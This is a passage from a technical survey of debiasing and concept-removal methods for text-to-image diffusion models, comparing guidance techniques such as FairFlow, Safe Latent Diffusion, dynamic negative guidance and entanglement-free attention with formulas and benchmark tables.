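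On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Debias Anything reduced the discrepancies for gender, age and race from 0.56–0.75 to about 0.20. If the measure is the same as Parihar and colleagues', a gender discrepancy of 0.20 is still a split of about 64 to 36. FID improved from 120.1 to between 110.6 and 114.7. DiffLens, which uses labelled images to find the relevant internal features, had a lower discrepancy for gender (0.046, with an FID of 112.8) and age, but a higher one for race (0.401).

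These results come from a single random seed per setting. D'Audiffret and colleagues also report that male nurses remained hard to produce, that changing eyeglasses shifted gender, and that the guidance worked only within a narrow range of strengths.

### FairFlow on FLUX and SD3

The transformers in FLUX.1-dev and SD3 have no bottleneck, so these methods have to act elsewhere. FairFlow, a debiasing method from 2026, steers a few of the transformers' layers. Chen and colleagues, who developed it, first searched for the layers where gender and race enter the image.

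They ran pairs of prompts that differed only in the attribute, using the same seed for both. During the first 30% of the path from noise to image, they replaced the image features from one layer of the first run with those from the second. They used LPIPS to measure how closely the result resembled the second run's image. The largest effects came from layers 2, 18, 26 and 54 in FLUX.1-dev and from layers 0, 1, 3, 19, 21 and 22 in SD3.

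For each attribute value, FairFlow learns one vector per selected layer. Training adjusts the vectors so that adding them to the first run reproduces the features and output of the second, and a penalty on long vectors discourages changes to things like the background. During sampling, FairFlow replaces the features h at a selected layer with

(‖h‖/‖h + αc‖) × (h + αc),

where c is the learned vector and α the strength. The first factor restores the original length. The operator sets the target by choosing how often to apply each value's vectors. Like the search, the intervention covers only the early part of sampling.

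On SD3, FairFlow adds the same vectors when calculating both the prompt and null-prompt estimates. Ordinary guidance multiplies only the difference between the two estimates, so this should limit how much the guidance scale amplifies the change. FLUX.1-dev is guidance-distilled and needs only one estimate.

Chen and colleagues compared five methods on 100 occupations, with six images each. FairImagen removes demographic information from the prompt's vectors, and BiasNeuron changes the network's weights. The fairness score for k groups is

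1 − Σ|share − 1/k| / (2(1 − 1/k)),

so 1 means equal shares and 0 means that only one group appears. For two groups, it is 1 minus twice the gap from 50%. The other measures are CLIP score and MUSIQ, a model that predicts how people would rate an image's visual quality without considering the prompt. Both are averages over the three fairness tests, and higher is better.

| Method on FLUX.1-dev | Fairness: gender / race / both | CLIP score | MUSIQ |
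|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.084 / 0.164 / 0.135 | 0.712 | 0.735 |
| Fair Diffusion | 0.244 / 0.464 / 0.323 | 0.680 | 0.741 |
| Weak guidance | 0.486 / 0.254 / 0.286 | 0.666 | 0.730 |
| FairImagen | 0.236 / 0.224 / 0.210 | 0.705 | 0.728 |
| BiasNeuron | 0.276 / 0.245 / 0.222 | 0.682 | 0.730 |
| FairFlow | 0.600 / 0.489 / 0.556 | 0.698 | 0.721 |

| Method on SD3 Medium | Fairness: gender / race / both | CLIP score | MUSIQ |
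|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.113 / 0.176 / 0.156 | 0.707 | 0.749 |
| Fair Diffusion | 0.648 / 0.468 / 0.452 | 0.574 | 0.488 |
| Weak guidance | 0.300 / 0.174 / 0.508 | 0.695 | 0.745 |
| FairImagen | 0.173 / 0.218 / 0.174 | 0.684 | 0.718 |
| BiasNeuron | 0.128 / 0.160 / 0.124 | 0.710 | 0.738 |
| FairFlow | 0.597 / 0.656 / 0.494 | 0.693 | 0.715 |

FairFlow had the highest fairness scores on FLUX.1-dev, with small losses in CLIP score and MUSIQ. On SD3, Fair Diffusion balanced gender slightly better than FairFlow but badly damaged the images. Weak guidance did slightly better than FairFlow at balancing gender and race together. FairFlow also lost more image quality in that combined test, where its MUSIQ fell to 0.670.

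A generator with a gender score of 0.600 may be closer to balance than the 70 to 30 split that score suggests. If Chen and colleagues averaged the score over occupations, even a perfectly fair generator would score only about 0.69 with six images per occupation, because six images often don't split three to three.

The Fair Diffusion results also call for caution. Chen and colleagues describe the method as adding instructions to the prompt, but Friedrich and colleagues' method edits noise estimates. Fair Diffusion added 6.0 seconds per image on SD3, compared with 0.06 for FairFlow and 0.17 for weak guidance. This suggests additional network evaluations, so the comparison may have used the original method. If so, the large drop in quality could come from an edit scale that was too strong for SD3.

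Chen and colleagues claim that text-based methods can miss some of the bias. To test this, they tracked SD3's internal text features and found that a neutral prompt's features soon drifted toward those of the stereotyped version. Steering only the image features reversed this drift. These findings support their claim, but weak guidance's result for gender and race together shows that changing the text can sometimes work just as well.

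The exact choice of layers matters less than training the vectors. Steering randomly chosen layers of SD3 still achieved about two thirds of FairFlow's improvement, with fairness scores of 0.430 for gender and 0.506 for race and slightly better CLIP scores. When Chen and colleagues subtracted one run's features from the other's instead of training the vectors, the images were as unbalanced as before. Increasing the strength raised the gender score only from 0.597 to 0.621, while MUSIQ fell from 0.739 to 0.656.

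## Removing a concept by guiding away from it

An operator who wants to remove a concept sets its target share to zero. The arithmetic is the same as for balancing, but there is no opposite concept to steer toward, because "no violence" doesn't describe any particular picture. A safeguard against violence also runs on every prompt, including many that would never have produced a violent image, so its effect on harmless images matters as much as its success in removing violence.

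### The negative prompt

Writing the exclusion into the prompt often fails because Stable Diffusion's text encoder handles negation badly. In *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues, 2024), the example is a gentleman from the 1800s "without a mustache", whom Stable Diffusion almost always draws with one. Many image generators therefore accept a second text, the *negative prompt*, which takes the place of the null prompt:

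guided = negative + w × (prompt − negative).

Putting the null prompt back into the formula shows what this does:

guided = null + w × (prompt − null) − (w − 1) × (negative − null).

A negative prompt gives ordinary guidance minus the unwanted concept's direction, with an edit scale of w − 1, where w is the guidance scale. At w = 7.5, the edit scale is 6.5. If one entry of the latent has estimates of 0.20 for the null prompt, 0.50 for the prompt and 0.40 for the negative prompt, ordinary guidance gives 2.45 and the negative prompt lowers it to 1.15. The method needs no extra network evaluation, but the user can't set the strength of removal separately from the guidance scale, and at w = 1 the negative prompt has no effect.

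Some papers use "negative prompting" for a slightly different formula that keeps the null prompt and subtracts a fixed multiple of the concept direction. Both versions apply the same weight at every step and across the whole image.

Guo and Du summarise 2024 work by Ban and colleagues, who found that a negative prompt cancels an unwanted object only after the object has begun to appear. In the first steps, the prompt can even produce the object it names, and Ban and colleagues got better results by starting it later.

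### Safe Latent Diffusion

Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, built the first widely used safeguard of this kind, usually abbreviated to SLD. It describes everything unwanted in a single text of 20 terms, from "hate" and "nudity" to "theft" and "weapons". With "unsafe" standing for the noise estimate for that text, each step computes

guided = null + w × (prompt − null − γ)

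γ = μ × (unsafe − null) + momentum.

The factor μ has a separate value for each entry of the latent. It equals |s × (prompt − unsafe)|, capped at 1, where prompt − unsafe is below a threshold λ, and 0 elsewhere. (The published formula uses "max", which would make 1 the minimum, but the explanation beside it describes a cap.) The rule resembles the one in *The Stable Artist*, and the warm-up and momentum work as in SEGA.

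With s = 1,000 and λ = 0.01, an entry of 0.50 for the prompt and 0.10 for the unsafe text gets no push, because the difference of 0.40 is above the threshold λ. An entry of 0.30 for the prompt and 0.50 for the unsafe text gets the full push, because the difference of −0.20 is below it. Only differences smaller than 0.001 in magnitude get a partial push, so μ is nearly always 0 or 1.

The threshold compares signed numbers, so when λ is close to 0, it selects entries where the prompt's estimate is lower than the unsafe text's. In a harmless picture, that could easily be about half of them, so SLD can alter images that contain none of the concepts on its list.

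Schramowski and colleagues recommend four settings:

| Setting | Warm-up steps | Scale s | Threshold λ | Momentum scale | Momentum β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Maximum | 0 | 5,000 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The weak setting usually removes superficial blood splatters but may leave nudity in an oil painting. The medium setting tends to put a nude figure in a bikini, and the two strongest add progressively more clothing. At the maximum setting, μ is close to 1 almost everywhere, so apart from momentum the formula becomes null + w × (prompt − unsafe), the rule composable diffusion uses to exclude a concept. Schramowski and colleagues noticed that images at this setting often resemble those from a negative prompt.

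I2P, a benchmark built to test the method and still in use, contains 4,703 prompts that real users wrote for Stable Diffusion and that were likely to produce inappropriate images in seven categories. A text classifier rated only 1.5% of these prompts as toxic, so blocking offensive words would have stopped few of them. The table gives results for Stable Diffusion 1.4, with ten images per prompt. Two image classifiers, Q16 and NudeNet, identified the inappropriate images. The FID was measured on images generated from 30,000 ordinary COCO captions, and the last column comes from a user study on another set of ordinary prompts.

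| Setting | Inappropriate images | FID | Rated at least as good as the original: quality / prompt adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 39% | 14.43 | – |
| Negative prompt | 18% | – | – |
| Weak | 29% | 15.81 | 63.7% / 60.9% |
| Medium | 19% | 16.90 | 62.4% / 59.5% |
| Strong | 13% | 18.28 | 63.1% / 59.6% |
| Maximum | 9% | 18.76 | 63.6% / 60.6% |

The negative prompt removed about as much as SLD's medium setting, so SLD removed more only at its two strongest settings. Those settings may have worked even better than measured, because Q16 tends to flag harmless images. Schramowski and colleagues estimate that the classifiers' false-alarm rate is roughly equal to the 9% measured for the maximum setting.

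FID got worse with each stronger setting, while the CLIP-based measure hardly changed. The user study can't rule out a small loss of quality. Schramowski and colleagues conclude from it that people slightly preferred the SLD images, but "at least as good" includes ties. If 30% of the answers had been ties, 33% would have favoured SLD and 37% the original.

SLD also reduced a difference between countries, although it does not aim for any particular proportion. For prompts made of a country's name and the word "body", more than 75% of the images for Japan showed explicit nudity, compared with an average of 35% over 50 countries. SLD's strong setting lowered the rate for Japan to 12.0% and the average to 9.25%. Countries with higher rates before SLD still tended to have higher rates afterwards, with a rank correlation of 0.52.

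### Why a constant push distorts

Koulischer and colleagues derived the push that would remove a concept exactly. Let p(c|x) be the probability that the noisy image x shows the concept c, and s(x) the score. Images without the concept have a density proportional to

p(x) × (1 − p(c|x)).

Taking the logarithm and the gradient gives

s(x | not c) = s(x) + ∇log(1 − p(c|x)).

By the chain rule, the last term equals −[p(c|x)/(1 − p(c|x))] × ∇log p(c|x). Bayes' rule turns ∇log p(c|x) into s(x|c) − s(x), the concept direction in terms of scores. Therefore

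s(x | not c) = s(x) + [p(c|x)/(1 − p(c|x))] × (s(x) − s(x|c)).

The direction is the same as a negative prompt's, but the weight in square brackets is the odds that the concept is present. The table compares this weight with a constant 6.5, the edit scale of a negative prompt at w = 7.5. The comparison is rough because in practice the sampler also amplifies the prompt's own direction.

| Probability that the concept is present | Exact weight | A constant 6.5 is |
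|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | about 640 times too strong |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6.5 times too strong |
| 0.9 | 9 | 28% too weak |

The constant is right only at a probability of about 0.87. At lower probabilities it changes the image more than necessary, and at higher ones it may not remove the concept.

A one-dimensional example shows how far off the result can be. Suppose each image is a single number. Images with the concept are centred at −2 and images without it at 2, each group has variance 1, and the two are equally common. At 2, the probability of the concept is 0.0003 and the difference s(x) − s(x|c) is 4. The exact push there is only about 0.001, but a constant weight of 1 gives a push of 4. With that constant weight, the target density is centred near 6, where the model has almost no images of either kind. With a weight of 6.5, the centre would be near 28.

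Koulischer and colleagues found a similar failure in their own one-dimensional test, and sampling with the exact weight avoided it. They caution that the failure may not be this drastic for real images, which have thousands of dimensions. The cause still applies, though. The concept's score is largest where an image is least like the concept, so reversing its sign has the strongest effect on images that don't need guidance.

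### Estimating whether the concept is present

The exact weight requires p(c|x), which a diffusion model doesn't report. *Dynamic negative guidance*, Koulischer and colleagues' method, estimates it from predictions that the sampler computes anyway. From the latent at one step, the network predicts the mean of the next latent twice, once for the concept's text (μ_c) and once without it (μ). After the step, the method checks which prediction the new latent x is closer to:

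new log p(c|x) = old log p(c|x) − (‖x − μ_c‖² − ‖x − μ‖²)/(2σ²),

where σ² is the variance of the noise that the sampler adds in that step.

Suppose the estimate starts at 0.10, which gives a weight of 0.11, and 2σ² is 1. If the concept's prediction is closer by 0.5 in squared distance, the estimate rises to 0.165 and the weight to 0.20. After four such steps, the estimate is 0.74 and the weight is 2.8. A fifth would take the estimate above 1, so the method caps it. If the concept's prediction had instead been farther away by 3 in the first step, the estimate would have dropped to 0.005 and the push would almost have vanished. Because evidence against the concept tends to be much stronger than evidence for it, the method also shrinks the differences in squared distance and adds a small upward bias.

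On CIFAR10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes, Koulischer and colleagues removed one class at a time. When they allowed very few images of the forbidden class to remain, their method gave a better FID and a more even mix of the other classes than SLD or a constant weight for all four forbidden classes they show.

For Stable Diffusion 2, Koulischer and colleagues replaced the estimate for the null prompt with the estimate for the actual prompt, and tried five prompts that imply an unmentioned object. With "English breakfast", both dynamic and constant guidance removed the egg. When the negative prompt was an unrelated skyline, the dynamic weight fell to zero and the picture stayed almost the same, while the constant weight altered a teacup. These results support the theory, but the test was small. The researchers did not measure FID on Stable Diffusion or use a detector to check how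 often the object was removed.

Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal Guidance*, argue that the approach suits a fixed list of classes better than free text. "Not a truck" means the other nine classes of CIFAR10, but "not violent" has no such definition, so the probability is hard to estimate and often stays in the middle of its range. The odds become unstable when the probability is near 1, where an error that turns 0.98 into 0.99 raises the weight from 49 to 99.

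Their own method avoids odds. At each step it measures how much closer the prompt's noise estimate is to the concept's than to the null prompt's:

presence = ‖prompt − null‖² − ‖prompt − concept‖².

With two entries, let the null estimate be (0, 0) and the concept's (1, 0). A prompt estimate of (0.9, 0.3) has a presence of 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80, and one of (0.1, 0.9) has a presence of 0.82 − 1.62 = −0.80. The method averages this quantity over the steps so far, with factors for the noise level and extra weight on the current step. If the total is below a limit τ, it leaves the prompt's estimate alone. Otherwise it makes the smallest change that brings the total down to τ, which has an exact solution:

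new estimate = prompt − (total − τ)/(k × ‖concept − null‖²) × (concept − null),

where k is twice the weight on the current step. In practice Choi and colleagues multiply the correction by a further constant above 1.

They tested nudity removal on P4D and MMA-Diffusion, two sets of prompts that other researchers designed to defeat safeguards. Each pair of numbers below gives the share of unsafe images, first for P4D and then for MMA-Diffusion. The FID compares 1,000 images generated from COCO captions with images the same model generates without a safeguard, so it measures how much the safeguard changes harmless images, not how realistic they are.

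| Method | Stable Diffusion 1.4: unsafe images | FID | SD3: unsafe images | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 85% / 95% | – | 68% / 49% | – |
| SLD, maximum | 79% / 89% | 62.6 | – | – |
| Constant weight | 34% / 45% | 51.7 | 14% / 9% | 35.8 |
| Dynamic negative guidance | 23% / 14% | 56.0 | 13% / 2% | 34.1 |
| Concept Removal Guidance | 3% / 16% | 36.1 | 6% / 2% | 35.5 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, dynamic negative guidance changed harmless images slightly more than a constant weight did, although the theory predicts the opposite. This fits Choi and colleagues' criticism that dynamic negative guidance estimates probabilities unreliably for free text. Their own method changed harmless images far less. On SD3, all three methods changed harmless images by similar amounts, so the advantage of Choi and colleagues' method there was that it removed the concept better on P4D.

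In tests on violence with Stable Diffusion 1.4, Concept Removal Guidance still left 25% to 30% of images unsafe, compared with 96% to 99% without a safeguard. Violence covers many scenes, and a list of words such as "blood" and "weapon" can miss some of them.

### Examples and detectors in place of a text

A *safe denoiser* describes what to avoid with example images. *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026) explains the idea, which began with image generators. Divide the training images into a safe part and a much smaller unsafe one, and let r be the probability that the current noisy latent came from the unsafe part. The best estimate D of the clean image is then a weighted average,

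D(all) = (1 − r) × D(safe) + r × D(unsafe),

and solving for the safe part gives

D(safe) = D(all) + [r/(1 − r)] × (D(all) − D(unsafe)).

The model supplies D(all), and a set of unsafe example images supplies an approximation of D(unsafe). The weight is again the odds. According to *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026), computing it exactly would require comparing the latent with nearly the whole training set at every step, so any practical version has to approximate it.

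In *Safety-Guided Flow*, Kim, Kim and Park (2026) put several such methods into one framework. They use the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how much two sets of samples differ, to define a force that pushes samples away from the unwanted examples. Drawing on methods for keeping robots away from obstacles, they conclude that the push must be strong during a critical early period and then fall to zero.

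A detector can also do the work. In *safe text-embedding guidance* by Na, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, the sampler first predicts the finished image from the current latent. A function g rates how safe that prediction is. For nudity, g uses the output of a detector, and for violence, CLIP's similarity to a description of violence. The method then changes the prompt's embedding E in the direction that raises the rating,

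new E = E + ρ × gradient of g with respect to E,

and runs the network again with the new embedding. If the predicted image is already safe enough, it skips the change. The noise estimate still comes from the model's response to a text, which Na and colleagues argue keeps the picture closer to what the model would normally produce than pushing the latent directly. In a two-dimensional test with a badly calibrated rating, it did stay closer to the correct distribution.

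The method also runs on FLUX because it needs only a predicted image, not a null-prompt estimate. The table shows results for the strongest of three settings on violent prompts. Similarity is 1 minus the LPIPS between images generated with and without the safeguard. FID is computed using 1,000 COCO captions.

| Model | Images judged safe | Similarity | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 11% → 70% | 0.60 | 56.58 → 57.77 | 32.67 → 32.00 |
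| SD3 | 12% → 68% | 0.57 | 53.70 → 54.91 | 33.44 → 32.93 |
| SDXL | 4% → 77% | 0.80 | 48.97 → 49.44 | 33.80 → 33.02 |

Images generated from ordinary captions lost little fidelity, but about three in ten violent prompts still produced an unsafe image on FLUX and SD3. A weaker setting on FLUX left FID unchanged but made only 53% of the images safe.

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, with the settings for nudity, the method improved FID on COCO captions from 23.22 to 22.00, while a negative prompt worsened it to 24.83. Na and colleagues take the improvement as a sign that the method preserves realism and diversity. However, the CLIP score also fell, from 31.96 to 31.14. Slightly lowering the guidance scale can have the same effect on both scores, so the better FID may come from weaker adherence to the prompt. Choi and colleagues used their own settings and compared the results with the original model's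 images. They found that the method changed harmless images more than any other guidance method they tested.

Computing the gradient raised memory use for four images from 8 to 45 gigabytes, or 23 with half-precision numbers. At full precision, sampling took between 1.5 and 3.2 times as long.

### When and where to push

Researchers disagree about when to apply the guidance. SLD waits for several steps, and Ban and colleagues recommend a late start. Kim, Kim and Park recommend a strong push early on, and their tests of safe generation confirmed this. *SP-Guard* (2025) also recommends a strong early push, scaled to a prompt's estimated risk and limited to the affected regions. The disagreement probably reflects different goals. A late start protects the layout when the unwanted thing is a detail, such as an egg on a plate. If the whole scene is unwanted, the layout has to change, but it has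 already formed by the later steps. Koulischer and colleagues found that the most active steps differed between prompts and even between runs, which favours having the sampler set the timing for each image.

*Decoupled Safety Control* (2026), from October, adds such a decision to an existing safeguard. At each step it considers two corrections, a fully suppressive one and a milder one that protects the prompt's content. It calculates four quantities for each:

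- how closely the correction matches the current evidence of unsafe content,
- how well it fits the direction that the prompt calls for,
- how much its suppressing part overlaps with the content to be preserved,
- how large a share of the image or of the prompt's words supports it.

It rejects corrections that fit the prompt poorly, overlap too much with the prompt's content or have too little support, then selects the remaining one that best matches the evidence of unsafe content. If neither correction qualifies, the underlying safeguard runs without one.

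The tests used SLD and SAFREE, a safeguard that filters unsafe components out of the prompt's embedding. On prompts from seven unsafe categories, 22.3% of Stable Diffusion 1.4's images were inappropriate. Decoupled Safety Control lowered SLD's rate from 17.0% to 13.1% and SAFREE's from 15.3% to 8.8%. On COCO captions, FID improved from 36.47 to 32.68 with SLD and from 25.29 to 20.95 with SAFREE, the latter better than the unprotected model's 25.04. CLIP scores fell by about 0.6 with both. On SD3 with SAFREE, the share of unsafe images for one set of nudity prompts fell from 27.8% to 3.8%, FID improved from 22.99 to 17.54, and the CLIP score dropped from 31.24 to 30.82. Because CLIP scores fell, part of the FID gain could reflect weaker guidance, as with safe text-embedding guidance.

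Example-based spatial guidance, from November 2026, also decides where to push. Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, argue that a single text for "sexual content" or "violence" mixes too many things to give a precise direction. They divide each concept into families, such as blood, brutal actions and weapons. Each family has harmful keywords, optional example images and safe counterparts, so that "naked body" has the counterpart "clothed person". The method works in three stages:

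1. It calculates the cosine of the angle between prompt − null and harmful − null. Once this exceeds a limit, guidance switches on and stays on.
2. It uses the network's attention maps to find where each family appears, and assigns each position in the latent to the family with the strongest response.
3. It adds s × mask × (safe − harmful) to the guided estimate, where the mask limits each family's direction to its own region.

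The last stage turns removal into replacement, so the sampler has something to move toward, as in Fair Diffusion.

Kil and colleagues compared methods on 1,000 nudity prompts from MMA-Diffusion with Stable Diffusion 1.4. A model that can interpret images sorted the results into four classes, and "safe" below includes images classed as partly safe. "Irrelevant" means the image no longer shows anything recognisable from the prompt. FID again measures the change from the original model's images on COCO captions. The methods in the last three rows change the network's weights.

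| Method | Safe | Unsafe | Irrelevant | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 35.9% | 63.8% | 0.3% | – |
| SLD, weak | 26.4% | 73.0% | 0.6% | 11.09 |
| SLD, maximum | 49.0% | 46.1% | 4.9% | 18.46 |
| SAFREE | 75.4% | 20.2% | 4.4% | 8.96 |
| SAFREE + safe denoiser | 73.5% | 23.7% | 2.8% | 7.44 |
| SAFREE + Safety-Guided Flow | 77.6% | 18.6% | 3.8% | 7.83 |
| Example-based spatial guidance | 84.2% | 15.4% | 0.4% | 6.31 |
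| UCE | 34.5% | 65.1% | 0.4% | 11.45 |
| RECE | 79.4% | 16.4% | 4.2% | 10.33 |
| SDD | 81.3% | 16.4% | 2.3% | 4.73 |

Example-based guidance removed more of the target concept than the other guidance methods and changed harmless images less. Adding a safe denoiser or Safety-Guided Flow to SAFREE mostly reduced the change to harmless images and hardly affected removal. SLD's weak setting did worse than no safeguard, and the difference was too large to be explained by chance with 1,000 prompts.

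Kil and colleagues also tested constant guidance and found it worse on both safety and CLIP score. Guiding at every step lowered the average safety rate over the seven I2P categories from 73.6% to 63.8% and the CLIP score from 0.255 to 0.240. Averaging the families into one direction also lowered the safety rate by 6 points.

On SD3, the method raised the safety rate on I2P from 41.2% to 65.0%, compared with 47.9% for SAFREE. It transferred better than the other guidance methods but still failed on about a third of the prompts. Someone also has to write the keywords and tune the settings for each new concept.

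### What else disappears

Detectors that give only a yes or no can miss damage, because a ruined image contains nothing to detect. On 79 prompts from another nudity benchmark, Kil and colleagues' four-class evaluator classified none of RECE's images as fully unsafe, but it classified 45.6% as irrelevant. A yes-or-no detector could have recorded complete success. The evaluator also makes errors, and its labels matched people's on 82.6% of the images both rated.

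Removing one artist's style shows what happens to related but harmless concepts. Choi and colleagues removed Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then asked for pictures in the styles of Picasso, Warhol, Caravaggio and Rembrandt. GPT-4o and 30 people tried to identify the artist. In each pair of success rates, GPT-4o's comes first and the people's second.

| Method | Van Gogh recognised | Other artists recognised |
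|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 80% / 84% | 90% / 80% |
| Constant weight | 40% / 38% | 74% / 82% |
| Dynamic negative guidance | 15% / 30% | 70% / 72% |
| Concept Removal Guidance | 10% / 26% | 78% / 82% |

GPT-4o's scores for the other artists fell by 12 to 20 points with every method, but people noticed a loss only with dynamic negative guidance. GPT-4o may have detected changes that people miss, or its judgements may be unreliable. Only 20 of the test's 100 prompts name Van Gogh, so a single image accounts for 5 points in GPT-4o's first column.

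A style can remain recognisable even when the picture changes a lot. In Na and colleagues' version of the test, GPT-4o identified the other artists in 95% of images after weight editing with UCE, 85% with safe text-embedding guidance and 89% with no intervention. UCE also changed those images more than twice as much as the guidance did, with an LPIPS of 0.18 against 0.08. An operator might prefer UCE because it keeps the remaining styles recognisable, but a user who wants the same picture as before would prefer the guidance.

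Broad safety texts probably cause similar losses elsewhere. SLD's list includes "weapons", "blood" and "suffering", which also occur in history paintings, medical illustrations and news scenes. COCO captions rarely describe such images, so a good FID on COCO is little evidence that SLD preserves them. Schramowski and colleagues recognise that others could use the technique for censorship and urge anyone who deploys SLD to state openly what it suppresses.

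### Editing the weights instead

Weight editing changes the network once, so it doesn't slow down image generation. UCE, described earlier as a balancing method, solves an equation for new cross-attention weights that redirect an unwanted concept. RECE repeats the process with texts that still bring the concept back. SDD trains the network further, which takes longer. But weight edits apply to every prompt, and the operator can't adjust their strength for a particular user as easily as they can change a guidance setting.

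The published comparisons disagree on which approach is better. In Kil and colleagues' tests, SDD and the older fine-tuning method ESD changed harmless images less than any guidance method did. In Choi and colleagues' tests, Concept Removal Guidance changed harmless images less than ESD did (FID of 36.1 versus 53.4). UCE cut the share of unsafe images on MMA-Diffusion from 95% to 36% in Choi and colleagues' tests but had no effect in Kil and colleagues' tests. The groups used different detectors and probably different versions of each method, so only comparisons within one study are reliable.

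Weight editing is harder to transfer to newer architectures. UCE and RECE change separate cross-attention layers, but SD3 and FLUX process text and image tokens together. *SafeRoPE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains small rotations for only the parts of FLUX's attention that respond most to unsafe content, and leaves the original weights unchanged. Guidance methods need less adaptation, though some use attention maps, which differ between architectures. Choi and colleagues describe their method as one layer of protection among several, because people can still find ways around any of these safeguards.

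## What balancing changes in the image besides the attribute

A method that balances gender should change only the apparent gender of some people, but it often also changes the clothing, background or image quality. Some methods even alter images that needed no balancing. Most measurements of these side effects use Stable Diffusion 1.5, and few include semantic guidance.

### How an edit spreads through the picture

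*Entanglement* occurs when steering one attribute unintentionally changes other features. It happens because a model learns features together. If the training photographs of one group show run-down houses more often, the direction for that group will also contain some of "run-down house", and adding the direction brings in both.

*Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested two methods on the prompt "face of successful man with his house", for which Stable Diffusion 1.5 shows men of few racial backgrounds. The methods were UCE and SelfDisc, which adds learned vectors to the network's internal features. Both produced more Black and Indian men, but they also changed the material and style of the houses and placed some groups in visibly poorer homes. The edits replaced a stereotype about who succeeds with one about how successful people of each race live,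 which a count of racial groups would not detect.

### Entanglement-free attention

Park and colleagues' own method, *entanglement-free attention* (EFA), tries to confine the edit to the person. It adds the vectors for an attribute text, such as "female person", to the prompt vectors that cross-attention averages, and a small convolutional network predicts how much attention each position in the latent should pay to them:

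output = softmax([QKᵀ/√d, A(z)]) × [V, V of the attribute].

QKᵀ/√d contains the usual scores for the prompt's words, A(z) contains the predicted scores for the attribute, and the square brackets join the two lists. The softmax turns all the scores into weights that add up to 1. Suppose a position has two prompt vectors with a score of 1 each. If the small network predicts −4 for one attribute vector, as it might in the background, that vector gets 0.3% of the weight. If it predicts 2, as it might on a face, the vector gets 58%.

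To train the small network, Park and colleagues generated 2,000 images for each attribute value and used a segmentation model to outline the people. They left the rest of Stable Diffusion unchanged. For "female", they added noise to images of women and trained with two kinds of prompt:

- With "female person", the picture already matches, so a penalty pushes the attribute's weights toward zero everywhere.
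- With "male person", the model has to recover the noise inside the person's outline, which requires bringing "female" back in. A penalty on the weights outside the outline protects the background.

EFA therefore learns to act strongly when the half-finished image looks masculine and hardly at all when it already looks feminine. During generation, it picks a random value for each image, as Fair Diffusion does, and needs no outlines.

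Park and colleagues tested 36 occupations with 160 images each, using only seeds for which the original model had produced a detectable face. They generated each image with and without the method from the same seed. To measure how much the method preserved, they excluded the person and compared the rest of the image by PSNR, where higher is closer, and LPIPS, where lower is closer. They also compared the whole image, including items such as a stethoscope, using feature vectors from DINO, an image-recognition model. Their measure of balance, the *deviation ratio*, is the largest gap between a group's share and an equal share, divided by the largest gap possible. With two groups, it is twice the gap from 50%.

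These results are for gender, using prompts that also describe a setting, such as a nurse in a hospital. Fine-tuning refers to Shen and colleagues' method. Concept Algebra edits the model's score only within a subspace for the chosen concept.

| Method | Deviation ratio | PSNR | LPIPS | DINO similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.71 | – | – | – |
| Concept Algebra | 0.69 | 16.69 | 0.185 | 0.834 |
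| UCE | 0.49 | 16.78 | 0.220 | 0.747 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.56 | 19.27 | 0.161 | 0.857 |
| SelfDisc | 0.31 | 14.01 | 0.321 | 0.618 |
| EFA | 0.06 | 29.70 | 0.049 | 0.941 |

EFA balanced gender best and changed the background least. Its PSNR was 10.4 higher than fine-tuning's, which corresponds to a squared error about eleven times smaller. The results for race were similar, with a deviation ratio of 0.06 and a PSNR of 28.55. On 14,926 captions for pictures without people, the FID between the original images and those from the gender version of EFA was 0.23, compared with 1.92 for fine-tuning, 11.65 for UCE and 15.78 for SelfDisc.

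The training penalties account for part of this. On plain occupation prompts, EFA's PSNR fell from 32.52 to 27.76 when it was trained without the penalty for images that already match, and to 29.31 when it was trained without the outlines. Even then, EFA preserved the background better than the other methods. Park and colleagues suggest that cross-attention finds the relevant region partly by itself, because "male person" and "female person" activate the same places.

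An average over all images understates how much a method like EFA changes the images it has to edit. When the target gender is drawn evenly, about half the images already show it, and EFA is trained to leave those almost unchanged. If half the images had a PSNR of 45 and the rest had 20, the average would be 32.5, the same as EFA's score on plain prompts. The LPIPS scores are more reassuring. Even if half the images had not changed at all, the others would average 0.082, still lower than the next best method's average of 0.117 over all its images.

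The comparison also gives little information about changes to the person. PSNR and LPIPS exclude people, and DINO similarity falls for wanted and unwanted changes alike, so none of the three would clearly show it if a method made every woman younger than the man she replaced. Not every occupation was balanced, either. For guards with plain prompts, the deviation ratio rose from 0.16 to 0.41, which means one gender made up about 70% of the images.

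Fair Diffusion was not tested. The closest substitute is in the supplement to *Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions* (2025), where Park and colleagues changed Concept Algebra to steer explicitly toward "female person" or "male person". This reduced its deviation ratio from 0.69 to 0.02, better than EFA's, but also changed more of the rest of the image, lowering PSNR to 15.05 and DINO similarity to 0.752.

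EFA slows image generation only slightly. A version for gender, race and age together added 0.29 seconds to the original 3.69 seconds per image, and 9.4% to the model's parameters. EFA works less well when faces in the original model's image are too indistinct for it to locate, as in some crowded scenes.

### Learned prompts and the first denoising steps

Some attributes, such as skin tone, are hard to describe precisely in words. ITI-GEN, an earlier balancing method, therefore learns three extra prompt vectors for each attribute value from reference photographs. Training compares two differences in CLIP's vector space, one between the photographs of two groups and one between the two prompts, and minimises

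loss = 1 − cosine(photograph difference, prompt difference).

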